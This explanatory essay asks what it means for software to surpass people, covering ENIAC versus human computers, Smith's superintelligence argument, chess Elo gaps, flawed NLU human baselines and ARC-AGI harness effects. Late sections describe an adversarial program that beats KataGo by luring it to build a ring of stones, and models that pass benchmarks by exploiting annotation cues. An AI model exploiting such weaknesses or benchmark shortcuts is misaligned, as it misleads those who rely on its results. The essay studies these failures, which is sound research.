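# Do computer programs already surpass humans? What "superior" means for software that does human work

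## What does it mean for a program to surpass a person?

Computer programs now do a great deal of work that people used to do by hand or in their heads, some of it faster than any person can. People disagree about whether this makes the programs superior or only faster. An early and well-measured test case comes from the years when the word "computer" changed its meaning. Until about 1945, a computer was a person who calculated for a living. Smithsonian magazine's *Before Computers Were Machines, They Were Women* (2026) describes six American workplaces that employed women as computers, among them Harvard's observatory and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. The women used slide rules and desk calculating machines to turn astronomers' observations into usable data, compile mathematical tables and process readings from aircraft experiments.

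During the Second World War, the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory recruited about two hundred women as computers to calculate trajectories, the paths of single shells. Many trajectories were needed to make a firing table, a small booklet in which a gunner looks up the right angle for firing at a distant target. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *The Need for Speed*, the table took account of wind, temperature and even the type of ground under the gun. *When Computers Were Women* (Light, 1999) quotes one of the women, Kathleen McNulty, on how they calculated a trajectory. The computer started with the shell's speed at the muzzle, the angle of the gun and a number representing the shell's behaviour in air. She then calculated the shell's position every tenth of a second, allowing for gravity and air pressure, using an equation with about fifteen multiplications and a square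 root. Near the speed of sound the shell wobbled, and she might cut the steps to a hundredth of a second. Every four lines she checked the arithmetic with Simpson's rule, a standard formula for summing a quantity that changes along a curve. At the end she interpolated to find the shell's highest point and where it landed.

The ENIAC (Electronic Numerical Integrator and Computer) took over this arithmetic. The university's Moore School of Electrical Engineering built it for the Army and dedicated it in February 1946. *The ENIAC Story* (Weik, 1961) gives the times needed to calculate the trajectory of a shell that flies for 60 seconds. A skilled person with a desk calculator took about 20 hours. The differential analyzer, a mechanical device that solved equations with turning wheels and shafts, took 15 minutes. The ENIAC took 30 seconds, which made it about 2,400 times as fast as the person.

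The 20-hour figure is somewhat uncertain. Kempf (1961) gives the same number in *Electronic Computers Within the Ordnance Corps*, but Weik helped Kempf with that history, so the two sources are not independent. The University of Pennsylvania gives 12 hours for the hand calculation, which lowers the factor to 1,440, and Smithsonian magazine gives 30 to 40 hours, which raises it to 3,600 to 4,800. Light reports times from twenty minutes to several days, depending on the method and the equipment. For a person using a desk calculator, a factor in the low thousands seems safe.

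So the ENIAC surpassed the human computers, but the factor of 2,400 compares only the machine's running time for one trajectory with the time one person needed using one kind of tool. The factor falls to 30 against the differential analyzer, and to 12 against two hundred people who each work on their own trajectory and together finish one every six minutes. The running time also leaves out preparation. In February 1946 the *New York Times* reported that the ENIAC had solved in 15 seconds a problem that would have taken a trained man several weeks. Light objects that this figure leaves out the time women spent setting the problem up. According to Weik, checking and set-up took weeks for a new problem.

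### Task, comparator, time budget and quality

"Surpasses" is incomplete in the same way as "is far away", which nobody can judge true or false without knowing from where. "Smarter" has the same problem. A writer in Time who asked whether readers or their phones were smarter found that the answer "depends on definitions in flux". We need to specify four things before we can judge whether a program surpasses a person.

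One is the task, a piece of work with a stated input, a stated goal and a way to judge the result. Calculating a single trajectory is a task in this sense, and calculating a whole firing table is a much larger one. A job is a bundle of tasks, and the ENIAC took over only some of those in the human computer's job. Somebody still had to translate the equations into switch settings and cable connections, and to find the burnt-out tube when the machine failed. The Army gave that work to six of the human computers, including McNulty.

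The comparator, the person or group a program is compared with, may be an average person, an expert, the best person alive, a team, or a person with tools. The choice matters even when comparing people with each other. Light quotes a 1942 memorandum from the US government's aeronautics agency in which engineers admit that the women computers calculated more rapidly and accurately than they would themselves, so a machine could have beaten the engineers and still lost to the women. Kempf mentions an abacus champion of Japan who defeated a man using an electric calculating machine. A team can also do what none of its members could do alone. At the Mathematical Tables Project, which the US government set up in 1938, the mathematician Gertrude Blanch broke complex calculations into steps so basic that people with only elementary skills could carry them out side by side. According to Smithsonian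 magazine, the project produced 28 volumes of tables.

The time budget is how long each side gets before anyone judges its result. Whoever makes the comparison has to choose whether to count preparation, and that choice can greatly affect the outcome, as it does with the ENIAC's 15 seconds.

The final element is the measure of quality, which for a trajectory is accuracy. The Moore School's *Description of the ENIAC and Comments on Electronic Digital Computing Machines* claims that the ENIAC was considerably faster than any non-electronic machine and in general more accurate than non-digital machines such as the differential analyzer. Either claim could have been true without the other. Everyone agrees that trajectories should be judged by accuracy, but people may not agree on how to judge a business plan or a letter of condolence. Two people can then disagree about which of two results is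 better without either being mistaken.

### Faster, better and out of practical reach

These four things can be written as Q(a, x, t), the quality that a person, team or program a reaches on task x within time budget t. The task x includes the agreed measure of quality. Q never falls as t grows, because a person or program given more time can still submit the earlier result. The performance of both people and programs varies, so Q is best read as an average over many attempts. Q does not include cost, so a program can have a higher Q than the people it replaces and still be more expensive.

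Let a be the program and b the comparator, and let q be some level of quality that matters, such as a correct answer.

The program is *faster* if it reaches q in less time than the comparator. In symbols, there is a time s at which Q(a, x, s) ≥ q while Q(b, x, s) < q, and a later time t at which Q(b, x, t) ≥ q. For example, a supermarket till totals forty prices as soon as the last item passes the scanner, while a careful shopper with a pencil takes a few minutes longer to reach the same total.

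The program is *better* if it reaches a higher quality in the same time: Q(a, x, t) > Q(b, x, t). Suppose a navigation program and a driver with a paper map each have one minute to choose a route across a city the driver doesn't know. Both routes reach the destination, but the program's is ten minutes shorter.

A result of quality q is *out of practical reach* for the comparator if Q(b, x, t) < q for every t up to T, where T is the longest time actually available, which may be set by a deadline or a working life. Suppose a historian wants every mention of one village in a library of 100,000 books. At 300 pages a book and a page a minute, the reading takes 500,000 hours, or 250 years of full-time work. The task is not difficult, but no single reader will ever finish it, whereas a program can search the scanned text in an afternoon. Kempf described problems of this sort, which had stayed unsolved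 for years because the calculations were "too formidable for a human to perform". A deadline can have the same effect as a short life. Weik remarks that the ENIAC's 30 seconds were half the shell's time of flight, so the machine could have the path ready before the shell landed. A person with a desk calculator would have needed about twenty hours.

These definitions overlap in one case. While the till shows the total and the shopper is still adding, the till is both faster and better, since the shopper has no total yet. Giving the person more time separates the two definitions. The shopper catches up completely, but the driver with the map may get closer to matching the phone after an hour's study, or may not, if the phone has traffic reports that no map contains. The philosopher Nick Bostrom relies on a similar distinction when he divides superintelligence (intellect far beyond the human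 kind) into speed, many minds combined, and a higher grade of thought.

The verdict can also depend on how many people the program is compared with. In the library example, 250 readers would finish in a year, a result that was out of practical reach for one reader. The task, the program and the standard are the same, but compared with the 250 readers, the program is only faster.

Whether a machine surpasses a person can depend on the deadline alone. Suppose the Army wants trajectories for a new kind of problem and measures quality by the number of correct trajectories delivered by the deadline. Suppose also that setting up the ENIAC takes three weeks (Weik says only "weeks") and that both sides work 48 hours a week. After one week, the person with the desk calculator has delivered two trajectories and the ENIAC none. After four weeks, the person has delivered nine, and the ENIAC has had one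 week of running time, enough for 5,760 trajectories at 30 seconds each. In practice it would have delivered fewer, because in its first years it broke down often and ran only for short periods without error, but even if it had been idle for most of that week, it would have delivered far more than nine.

### Language models, agents and jagged abilities

Most of the current argument is about newer programs, namely language models and agents. A language model is a program that developers train on a very large body of text, at first to predict how the text continues, until it can answer questions, translate, write computer code and do many other tasks that consist of producing text. An agent is a program that takes a goal and carries out many steps with tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, with little or no human help between steps. Agents are now usually built around a language model.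 The abilities of these programs are *jagged*, meaning far above human level in some tasks and below it in others that look similar.

Older programs were uneven in a simpler way. In 2019 a blog post from the Netherlands eScience Center described every AI technique then on the market as "very good at one thing" and terrible at practically everything else. Its example was a program that could beat any human at the board game go but could make nothing of stones laid out in a pattern from outside the game. The post also played down the word "superhuman", which means only better than a human at something, a standard that dogs' noses and the strength of oxen have met for thousands of years. The point about the word still holds, but the description of the programs is out of date. A single language model takes on many kinds of task, and it can do well at one and badly at another that a person would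 expect to be about equally hard. Its performance on one task is therefore a poor guide to its performance on the next, whereas everyone knew where the go program's competence stopped.

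## Why do some people say that superintelligence already exists?

Some people look at these jagged abilities and conclude that superintelligence has already arrived. According to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), Elon Musk said so in November 2026. A mathematician at the AI company Anthropic had just announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. Musk rested his claim on that one result. The economics writer Noah Smith had made a broader case early that year in *Superintelligence is already here, today* (2026). His argument has four premises:

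1. Computers have long had speed, memory and tirelessness far beyond any person's.
2. Language models added language, pattern recognition and the handling of concepts at roughly human level.
3. A program that combines these abilities does mental work that no person can do.
4. A program that does such work is superintelligent, even if people are still better at some tasks.

It follows that today's AI is already superintelligent. Smith states premises 1 to 3 outright. Premise 4 is a general rule that he needs but defends only by analogy.

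Premise 1 is hard to dispute after the ENIAC. Premise 2 is modest, because Smith does not claim that language models reason better than people. He thinks they may never be much better at judgement or intuition, since people may already be close to the limit of those abilities. As an example, he writes that talking about mathematics with Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, is like talking to a superhuman, but that Tao would sound like a fairly smart ordinary person when discussing where to get lunch. On this view, language models supplied a missing piece, and most of computers' superiority comes from abilities they had before 2022.

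Smith's main example for premise 3 is reading. A program can go through an entire scientific literature in a few minutes and extract many of its basic conclusions. He adds that a program can be expert in every complex subject at once, needs no sleep, and writes text, code and proofs much faster than anyone. Writing speed is a weaker example than reading, because a person can write the same paragraph more slowly. No single reader could practically get through a whole literature, though a university department perhaps could. Asia Times republished the essay with comments from Smith's readers. One of them, a theoretical physicist, asks a model whether some concept exists in other disciplines, and it lists several fields that have the same idea under different names, which few physicists read widely enough to do.

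Smith defends premise 4 by comparing people with animals. He writes that chimpanzees have better working memory than people and are better at game theory, and that his pet rabbit can tell apart sounds that he cannot. Nobody concludes from this that people aren't truly intelligent. Human abilities are uneven too, he argues, so AI can be superintelligent even if people outperform it at some things.

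The analogy supports half of Smith's argument, since people are more intelligent than chimpanzees despite losing to them at a few tasks. But nobody calls chimpanzees superintelligent for winning at those tasks, so we still need to know which wins count. Smith answers that people took over the planet despite their worse memory. That is a sensible reason to rank people above chimpanzees, but today's AI has not taken over anything, and Smith lists several things it would need first, such as robots and long-term memory.

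Smith moved to this position quickly. In *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (February 2026), he wrote that people would stop being the most intelligent beings on the planet within a couple of years, and arguably already had. His evidence was that AI wins gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and gets top marks in graduate courses, which most people can't do. The later essay compares AI with "even the smartest human being" instead of most people. In the middle of the year he wrote that superintelligence, or whatever one wants to call it, is certainly here, but that little had changed. People still drive to work, sit in front of a computer and collect a paycheck. Employment has held up, and productivity growth is decent but not amazing.

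None of this contradicts his argument, which is about what programs can do, not how fast offices, factories and laws will adapt. But people worried about superintelligence because they expected it to transform the world soon after it arrived. If it can arrive without changing daily life, we learn much less from its arrival than we thought we would.

### One random person as the measure

The computer scientist Julian Togelius reached a similar conclusion fourteen years earlier, when programs were much weaker. *Human intelligence is overrated* (2012) starts with things that people do badly, such as raising 3425 to the power of 542. The result has 1,916 digits, and a person would need hours to work it out. Togelius then turns to tasks that people are supposed to be good at. Software could already land a jet plane, which very few people can do, and it could tell apart the faces of millions of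 Facebook users, while a person has a couple of hundred friends to recognise.

Togelius accepts that these are different programs and that a chess program can't land a plane, but he applies the same test to people. An arbitrary person would probably know what to do in at most one of these situations: in the cockpit of a landing jet, in a semiconductor factory, in the Oval Office, in the kitchen of a gourmet restaurant, on horseback in Siberia, or in the Amazon jungle with only a spear. He concludes that if humans are the measure, AI research has already succeeded.

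The comparison is lopsided because it sets one person against every program ever written. All software should be compared with all people, including pilots, cooks and riders. Togelius has a partial answer, since almost any computer can land the plane once someone loads the right software, whereas a cook would need long training. But people had to write that software, as his readers pointed out in the comments. Language models have strengthened his argument since 2012. Although a single program can't ride the horse, it can now say something useful about all six situations.

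Togelius did not call the programs of 2012 superintelligent. He thought it would take time and a lot of hard work to make computers truly generally intelligent, and he didn't want researchers to stop at the human level. That would be like declaring the car finished when it first became as fast and reliable as a horse-drawn carriage.

### Deep Blue and the AI effect

Smith writes that a hundred years ago, people counted fast calculation and a good memory as intelligence. Once computers had both, people began to reserve the word for what machines still couldn't do, such as logical reasoning and conversation. Many people in the field also complain that a skill stops counting as intelligence once a machine has it, and they call this the AI effect.

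In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 points to 2.5. The philosopher Tim van Gelder described the reactions in *Into the Deep Blue Yonder* (1997). Those he calls alarmists saw the first of an army of superhuman intellects. The "deflationists" saw an overgrown cash register, and thought the match about as interesting as a pole-vaulter competing against a helicopter. IBM sided with the deflationists, saying that Kasparov played with insight and imagination while Deep Blue just cranked out billions of possibilities. Van Gelder suspects that the company took this position because it did not want the public to see it as Dr Frankenstein.

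Van Gelder concludes that Deep Blue had some real intelligence about chess. Contrary to one deflationist argument, it could not have searched mindlessly through every possibility. A chess position typically offers about 35 moves, so there are about 2.8 million billion ways to play the next ten moves, five by each side. Deep Blue considered almost a quarter of a billion moves a second and would have needed more than four months to look at them all. It had to ignore nearly all of them, using rules of thumb that a team including a grandmaster had spent years refining.

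The deflationists also argued that Deep Blue could only play chess. It couldn't play checkers, hold a conversation or do the weekly shopping. Here the change of standard looks like a correction. People had treated chess as a sign of general intelligence because any person who plays it well can also talk and buy groceries. Deep Blue played well but could do neither, so winning at chess became poor evidence of any other ability. Van Gelder explains the gap by distinguishing formal intelligence, which suits closed domains with exact rules, from common sense, which we need when nobody can list the options and almost anything might be relevant.

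A redefinition is harder to defend when its proponents won't say in advance what result they would accept. Van Gelder did commit himself, using conversation as his standard example of common sense and guessing that machines might take centuries to acquire it. Language models now converse routinely. Anyone who relied on conversation as the test in 1997 has to accept the result or explain what was wrong with the test.

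The history of chess is also a problem for some people who say that superintelligence is here or nearly here. Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer at Meta, argued after the Riemann announcement that AI had exceeded the intellectual difficulty of nearly every major human field. In other fields, it had needed context and know-how, he wrote in a post quoted in Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*, and "lack of raw intelligence was not the bottleneck". People once reasoned the same way about chess, assuming that a machine able to do what people find hardest could do the rest.

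Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied to Musk that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice, while no car could yet drive itself in all conditions without human help. NDTV reports that other users responded that self-driving cars already carry paying customers and that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. They have a point about the cars, but LeCun's example still weakens Wang's inference, because how hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for a program.

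The AI effect doesn't establish Smith's conclusion either. If we count calculation as intelligence again, the ENIAC was already superhuman at one kind of intelligence in 1946, but hardly anyone would say that superintelligence has existed since then.

### Superior at nearly everything

The usual definitions of superintelligence rule out Smith's conclusion. In the 1960s the mathematician I.J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. A petition from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute refers to AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* quotes both and adds that nobody has achieved it yet. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* sets the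 bar at exceeding the best humans across nearly all cognitive domains. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams writes of "virtually every cognitive task" and treats superintelligence as still to come. Even Wang wrote only that it "is arriving", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

Let Q(a, x, t) again be the quality that a reaches on task x in time t. Under these definitions, a is superintelligent only if Q(a, x, t) > Q(b, x, t) for every person b and nearly every cognitive task x. Smith's examples show at most that this inequality holds for every person b and *some* important tasks x. He grants that people still do some things better and that AI is only about equal to them at others, so his conclusion is false by the usual definitions. This is an objection to premise 4, that doing work beyond any person's reach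 is enough for superintelligence, and not to his claims about what the programs can do.

Smith knows the usual definition but thinks it is relevant to a different question. He says that whether AI will surpass people at everything matters for whether it replaces their jobs, but that AI wouldn't need to be better at every cognitive task to control the planet. He is in effect proposing a new definition. He is free to do that, and NDTV notes that researchers have no universally agreed threshold. But many people who read that superintelligence is here will understand the word in its older sense and believe something false.

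Outperforming "all humans" can mean beating each person individually or beating everybody together. Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT, told CBS News that AIs smarter than all 8 billion people put together "would certainly count". Smith compares AI with one person at a time. By that standard, the economist Glen Weyl has an equally good case for saying that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years, as he does in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025). He means corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, which have capabilities that people lack on their own. A car company, for example, can make thousands of cars a week, which no individual could do in a lifetime. Weyl accepts this result, but if Smith wants the word to mark something new, he needs to compare AI with something more capable than an individual.

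### Many kinds of intelligence

The technology writer Kevin Kelly would reject both Smith's definition and the usual one. In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, he calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept because intelligence is not a single quantity. Nobody has a measure that could rank an octopus, a horse and a parrot by intelligence, for example. A squirrel, he says, can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns. Google's memory is far beyond ours, but we don't call Google a superhuman AI because we do many things better. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney say much the same about current systems. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes them as saying that there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing".

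Kelly is right about mixed cases. Suppose a program is better than a certain lawyer at mathematics and worse at judging whether a witness is lying. Neither is smarter until someone decides how much each ability counts, and reasonable people may decide differently. But we can still rank some pairs, even though intelligence has many dimensions. If the program were better than the lawyer at everything we could think of testing, it would be smarter however we weighted the abilities. Mathematicians call an ordering that ranks only some pairs a partial order.

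The usual definition holds up fairly well against Kelly's objection because it requires superiority at nearly everything, though people could still argue over the few exceptions that "nearly" allows. The objection is a bigger problem for Smith, because a jagged program that beats us at some things and loses at others is exactly the mixed case. He partly conceded this in February, when he wrote that there is "no single unarguable measure of intelligence", but he added that it doesn't matter, because a submarine doesn't paddle its fins and still goes faster than any fish. But a submarine and a fish are easy to compare because speed is a single dimension. Without premise 4, Smith still has separate comparisons (the program reads more, writes faster, covers more subjects) but no rule for combining them.

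Kelly also predicts, less convincingly, that no single machine mind will ever do everything better than we do, because engineers can't optimise every dimension at once and a general tool performs worse than specialised ones. But a general program could be worse than each specialised program at its speciality and still be better than people at everything. A family car, for example, is slower than a racing car and carries less than a lorry, yet it is faster than any runner and carries more than any porter.

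### Why do people still have to direct it?

The physicist who admired the model's knowledge of other fields had been working with it on a computational project for a few months. In the comments on Smith's essay, another reader raised a more practical difficulty, asking him why he was working at all if the model was truly superintelligent, and whether he couldn't just tell it to do his job.

Part of the answer is that somebody has to decide what is worth doing, and this doesn't count against Smith. An architect may be far better than her client at designing houses, even though the client tells her what kind of house he wants. Smith expects people to keep telling AI what kind of mathematics they want and why. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (November 2026) reported that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies.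 Supplying strategies is closer to doing part of the work.

People also have to step in because the programs make mistakes. The physicist replied that the model can do some things in minutes that would take a doctoral student days, but it also makes foolish assumptions that no person would make and needs close supervision. Nick Bostrom points to a related weakness, that current AIs do not keep learning as they work. In an interview quoted by The Week, he says that using one is like working with a brilliant and very well-educated recruit, but it is "always their first day at the job".

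This weakens premise 3, the claim that the program does mental work that no person can do. If a scientist couldn't do the work without the program, and the program can't do it reliably without a scientist to catch its errors, then the credit belongs to both. The problem is worse for some of Smith's examples than for others, because one mistake can invalidate a proof, while a summary of a thousand papers is still useful with a few mistakes in it.

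People disagree about how much supervision the programs still need, even in AI research. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, sets out both sides. The writer Ramez Naam takes OpenAI's data to mean that AI can still automate only short chunks of research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, guesses that perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration in Anthropic's AI progress is due to AI. Both could be right, since a program that needs a person's attention after every short chunk of work can still make that person much faster.

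## How far do programs beat people at single tasks?

In chess, nobody has to supervise the program or check its work, because the rules settle who has won. Unlike an exam, chess also has no top score, so a program can always get stronger and we can measure how far ahead of people it is.

The strongest human player, Magnus Carlsen of Norway, had a rating of 2823 in August 2026, according to ChessTV's *Top 10 Chess Players in the World (August 2026)* (2026). His rating was 2860 in blitz, where each player has a few minutes for the whole game. The strongest chess program, or engine, is Stockfish, which is free to download. CCRL (2026), a project that plays engines against one another, gave Stockfish 17.1 a blitz rating of 3792 in May. Version 18 is stronger still, gaining up to 46 points over version 17 in the Stockfish project's tests.

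All of these are Elo ratings, which predict results with a formula. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as nothing. Two equal players have d = 0, so E = 1/2. The formula can also be written as E/(1 − E) = 10^(d/400). In other words, every 400 rating points multiply by ten the ratio of the stronger player's points to the weaker player's.

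At blitz, the gap between Stockfish and Carlsen is 932 rating points. Since 10^(932/400) is about 214, Stockfish would score about 214 points for every point Carlsen scored, so its expected score E is about 0.995. Carlsen could expect roughly one draw in a hundred games and no wins, which is about what a strong club player could expect against him. Slightly older ratings, 3700 for the best engines and 2837 for Carlsen, give a gap of 863 points and nearly the same expected score, 0.993.

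The two ratings, however, come from separate pools. CCRL calculated its list from almost two million games among 2,782 programs, with no human players. Elo predicts results only from the difference between two ratings, so adding 300 points to every engine's rating would not change any prediction about games between engines. We therefore can't use the list to place Stockfish exactly on the human scale. But if the engine ratings are 300 points too high, the gap falls to 632 points and Stockfish's expected score to 0.974 per game, and Carlsen would still be expected to score only two or three points in a hundred games.

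Stockfish and Carlsen have a similar amount of time in this comparison, a few minutes, so Stockfish is better and not only faster. The lead is fairly new. Deep Blue's estimated rating in 1997 was about 2850, which would put it roughly level with the best players alive now.

### Is a program that reads X-rays superhuman?

Few tasks have a rating list like this. In 2017, researchers compared CheXNet, a program that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays, with four radiologists, and it did better than three of them. It was certainly better than 99 per cent of people, since fewer than 1 per cent are radiologists, but so is any newly trained radiologist. If "superhuman" means better than the best expert, CheXNet was not superhuman, because one of the four radiologists did better.

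Four radiologists are also too few to show where the program ranks in the profession. A program exactly as good as the median radiologist would have an even chance of beating any radiologist picked at random, and so a 5/16 chance (about 31 per cent) of beating at least three out of four. The result is therefore weak evidence even that CheXNet was better than average.

For other tasks, people disagree about what to measure. A persuasive program might change many people's minds slightly or a few people's minds a lot. It might be better than any person at getting strangers to donate five dollars but fail to get an alcoholic to enter a clinic. It also matters whether the program may read about its target beforehand, though this matters less for a television presenter's work than for a salesman's, because a presenter speaks to everybody at once.

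Differences in effort and cost also complicate the comparison. OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5 per cent on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that most people find fairly easy, while the average crowdworker got about 64 per cent on a similar set. But o3 tried each puzzle 1,024 times, which cost about $3,000 a puzzle, while a person would do one for about $5. The cost of using a program quickly fell below a person's. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, has since verified a score of 98 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 52 cents a puzzle.

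### What was wrong with the human baselines?

To test language skills, researchers usually use a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an answer key. They compare the program's score with a human baseline, the score of some group of people on questions from the same set. The best-known example was SuperGLUE, a collection of language tasks from 2019. Early in 2021, a Microsoft program called DeBERTa averaged 90.3 on it, against 89.8 for people. Two years later, the human baseline ranked eighth on the leaderboard.

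Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, checked where the human scores for natural language understanding (NLU) had come from. They found that on almost every SuperGLUE task, people had answered only a small part of the test, while the programs had answered all of it. For six of the tasks, the human sample was 100 questions. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, that was 3 per cent of the test set.

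People scored 89 per cent on a sample of 100 BoolQ questions, so the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is √(0.89 × 0.11/100), or about 3 percentage points. The best of the five leading programs scored 92.4 per cent, just over one standard error higher. Sampling errors like these could easily have produced the half-point lead in the overall average that made DeBERTa "superhuman".

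The people also had little reason to try hard. For one reading task, the organisers paid crowdworkers an average of $3.60 an hour. On SQuAD, another reading test, the organisers advised workers to do five questions in two minutes, or 24 seconds each. Hurried or poorly paid workers are a strange standard of comparison, especially when chess programs had to beat the world champion. Some of the organisers' choices did help the people. On most SuperGLUE tasks, the human answer was the majority vote of several workers, which is usually more accurate than one person's answer.

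The answer key also contained mistakes. One question asked what causes changes in an object's motion, and the key marked "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false. Another question was about a passage explaining that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo. It asked whether washing your hair with shower gel is bad, and the key gave "true" as the answer. Anyone who understood the passage would answer "false". A program can still match the key if it has learned accidental patterns in how the question-writers worked, so a faulty key can lower the human score without lowering the program's.

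Declerck and colleagues also collected evidence that programs had done well for the wrong reasons. On several tests of whether one sentence follows from another, programs did surprisingly well without seeing the first sentence, because the test writers had often used words like "not" to create contradictions. On a set of factual questions, a program called BART got 76 per cent right when both the question and the answer were in its training data, but less than 2 per cent when neither was.

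Computers mark the answers for leaderboards, so researchers choose tasks that a computer can mark. This leaves out much of what people do with language, such as explaining why an answer is correct. A program could reach human level on every test of this kind and still be far worse than a person at conversation.

Declerck and colleagues say the evidence doesn't show whether people or the programs were better, and the programs they discuss are long out of date. ChatGPT, which was new when they wrote, got only 58 per cent on a SuperGLUE task about causes and effects where the human baseline was 100. Today's language models are much stronger, so the old faults don't cast doubt on whether programs can now match people on such questions. Because of those faults, though, it makes sense to ask who the humans were whenever somebody reports that a program has beaten them.

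### From a score to an ability

Even if the baseline is sound and the answer key is correct, a high score may not show the ability that interests us. People care more about whether a program can price their insurance than about whether it does well on a mathematics test. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) uses this example to introduce construct validity, a term from psychology for whether a test measures what it is supposed to.

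Psychologists give people many tests and look for a few hidden abilities that would explain the pattern of scores. Researchers who do the same with language models face a problem that doesn't occur with people, because bigger models do better on almost everything. The main "ability" the method finds is therefore largely a stand-in for the model's size. Kearns's thesis separates size from ability with a statistical model in which a language model's size affects its abilities, and those abilities affect its scores, with some measurement error. When fitted to results from a public leaderboard, the statistical model predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than a method that treated the scores as free of error.

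That is progress, but it also shows how much we take for granted with people. A person who passes a hard mathematics exam can almost certainly also solve the same problems with the names changed. Kearns cites several studies in which changes this small drastically shifted a language model's score. Newer models may be less sensitive, but someone has to test them for it, because a score alone doesn't show this.

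Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, question calling a problem solved once the best program, working alone, passes a human baseline. They would keep such tests as a quick first check but want researchers to test how well people do when they work with the program. Most benchmarks reward a confident answer and give no credit to a program that asks what the user meant or admits that it is unsure. Two programs with equal scores may therefore differ greatly in usefulness.

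The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 as an attempt to test a more general ability. It consists of small game-like environments without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. The best score by a leading model at release was 0.5 per cent, and by late July Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30 per cent. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported two results for OpenAI's newest model, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent.

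The model was the same both times, but it ran in a different harness, the software that shows a model the state of the game and passes its moves back. Astra scored 62.7 with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's model. The other harness let Astra use features that OpenAI had designed for managing context, the limited amount of text a model can work with at one time. Managing context matters in a long game, where the player has to keep track of what it has already tried.

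The foundation prefers the score of 62.7 for comparing models, because it gives no company an advantage. For judging whether any program can do what people do in these games, 99.9 is the better score, since people are allowed to use their own memories and it doesn't matter which part of a program does the remembering. But the 37-point gap suggests that the same model may do much worse with other software around it. Even a score of 99.9 can't show that a program is far better than people, as a chess rating can, because the scale ends at 100.

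### Can a weak player beat a superhuman program?

A chess rating averages results over many games against ordinary opponents, most of whom are simply trying to play well. A program may get very different results against an opponent who looks for its weaknesses. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* notes that people still had "anti-computer" strategies long after Deep Blue beat Kasparov.

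The Go program KataGo is far stronger than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program solely to beat it. The attacker won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateurs could easily beat the attacker at ordinary Go. Its best strategy was to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then slowly surround the ring. KataGo didn't respond until it was too late to save the stones. Human experts learned this strategy and used it to beat superhuman programs without help from a computer.

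No set of Elo ratings can describe these results. The amateur beats the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateur. Elo gives each player a single number, so if the amateur is rated above the attacker and the attacker above KataGo, the amateur must also be rated above KataGo.

KataGo's average expected score against its usual opponents is close to 1, which is what people mean when they call it superhuman. But against at least one possible opponent, its expected score is less than 0.03. A program can be far ahead of every person on average and still have a worst case that no professional player would tolerate.

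The comparison is somewhat unfair to KataGo, because the attacker could practise against a frozen copy of it for as long as necessary. Nobody can do this to a human professional, who would remember losing a ring of stones and watch for it next time. But being able to learn between games is a real advantage that people have over a program that can't.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways to repair the weakness. One trained the program on positions that contained the trick, another had attacker and defender improve in turn over many rounds, and the last replaced the program's neural network with one of a different design. Some stopped the known attacks, but none held up against a newly trained attacker. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring.

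This is discouraging, because such a fault should be easier to fix in Go than in most other tasks. The rules never change, and the program was extremely strong to begin with. How much the worst case matters depends on the task. Someone studying Go with KataGo can ignore it, but a bank that uses a program to detect fraud can't, because fraudsters will look for a similar weakness and exploit it repeatedly.

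### How quickly do machines outstrip people?

Stockfish and KataGo are far ahead of people, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, expects the same to happen quickly with every task. MIRI's *The Problem* claims that AI vastly outstrips any human at a task X "as soon as AI can do X at all (or very soon afterwards)". MIRI thinks it would be incredibly strange if this pattern held for every skill that AI already has but not for the remaining ones, such as original science and engineering.

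Its main example is Go. Within a year, programs went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one to the best. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of human games or strategy and within three days became stronger than any person.

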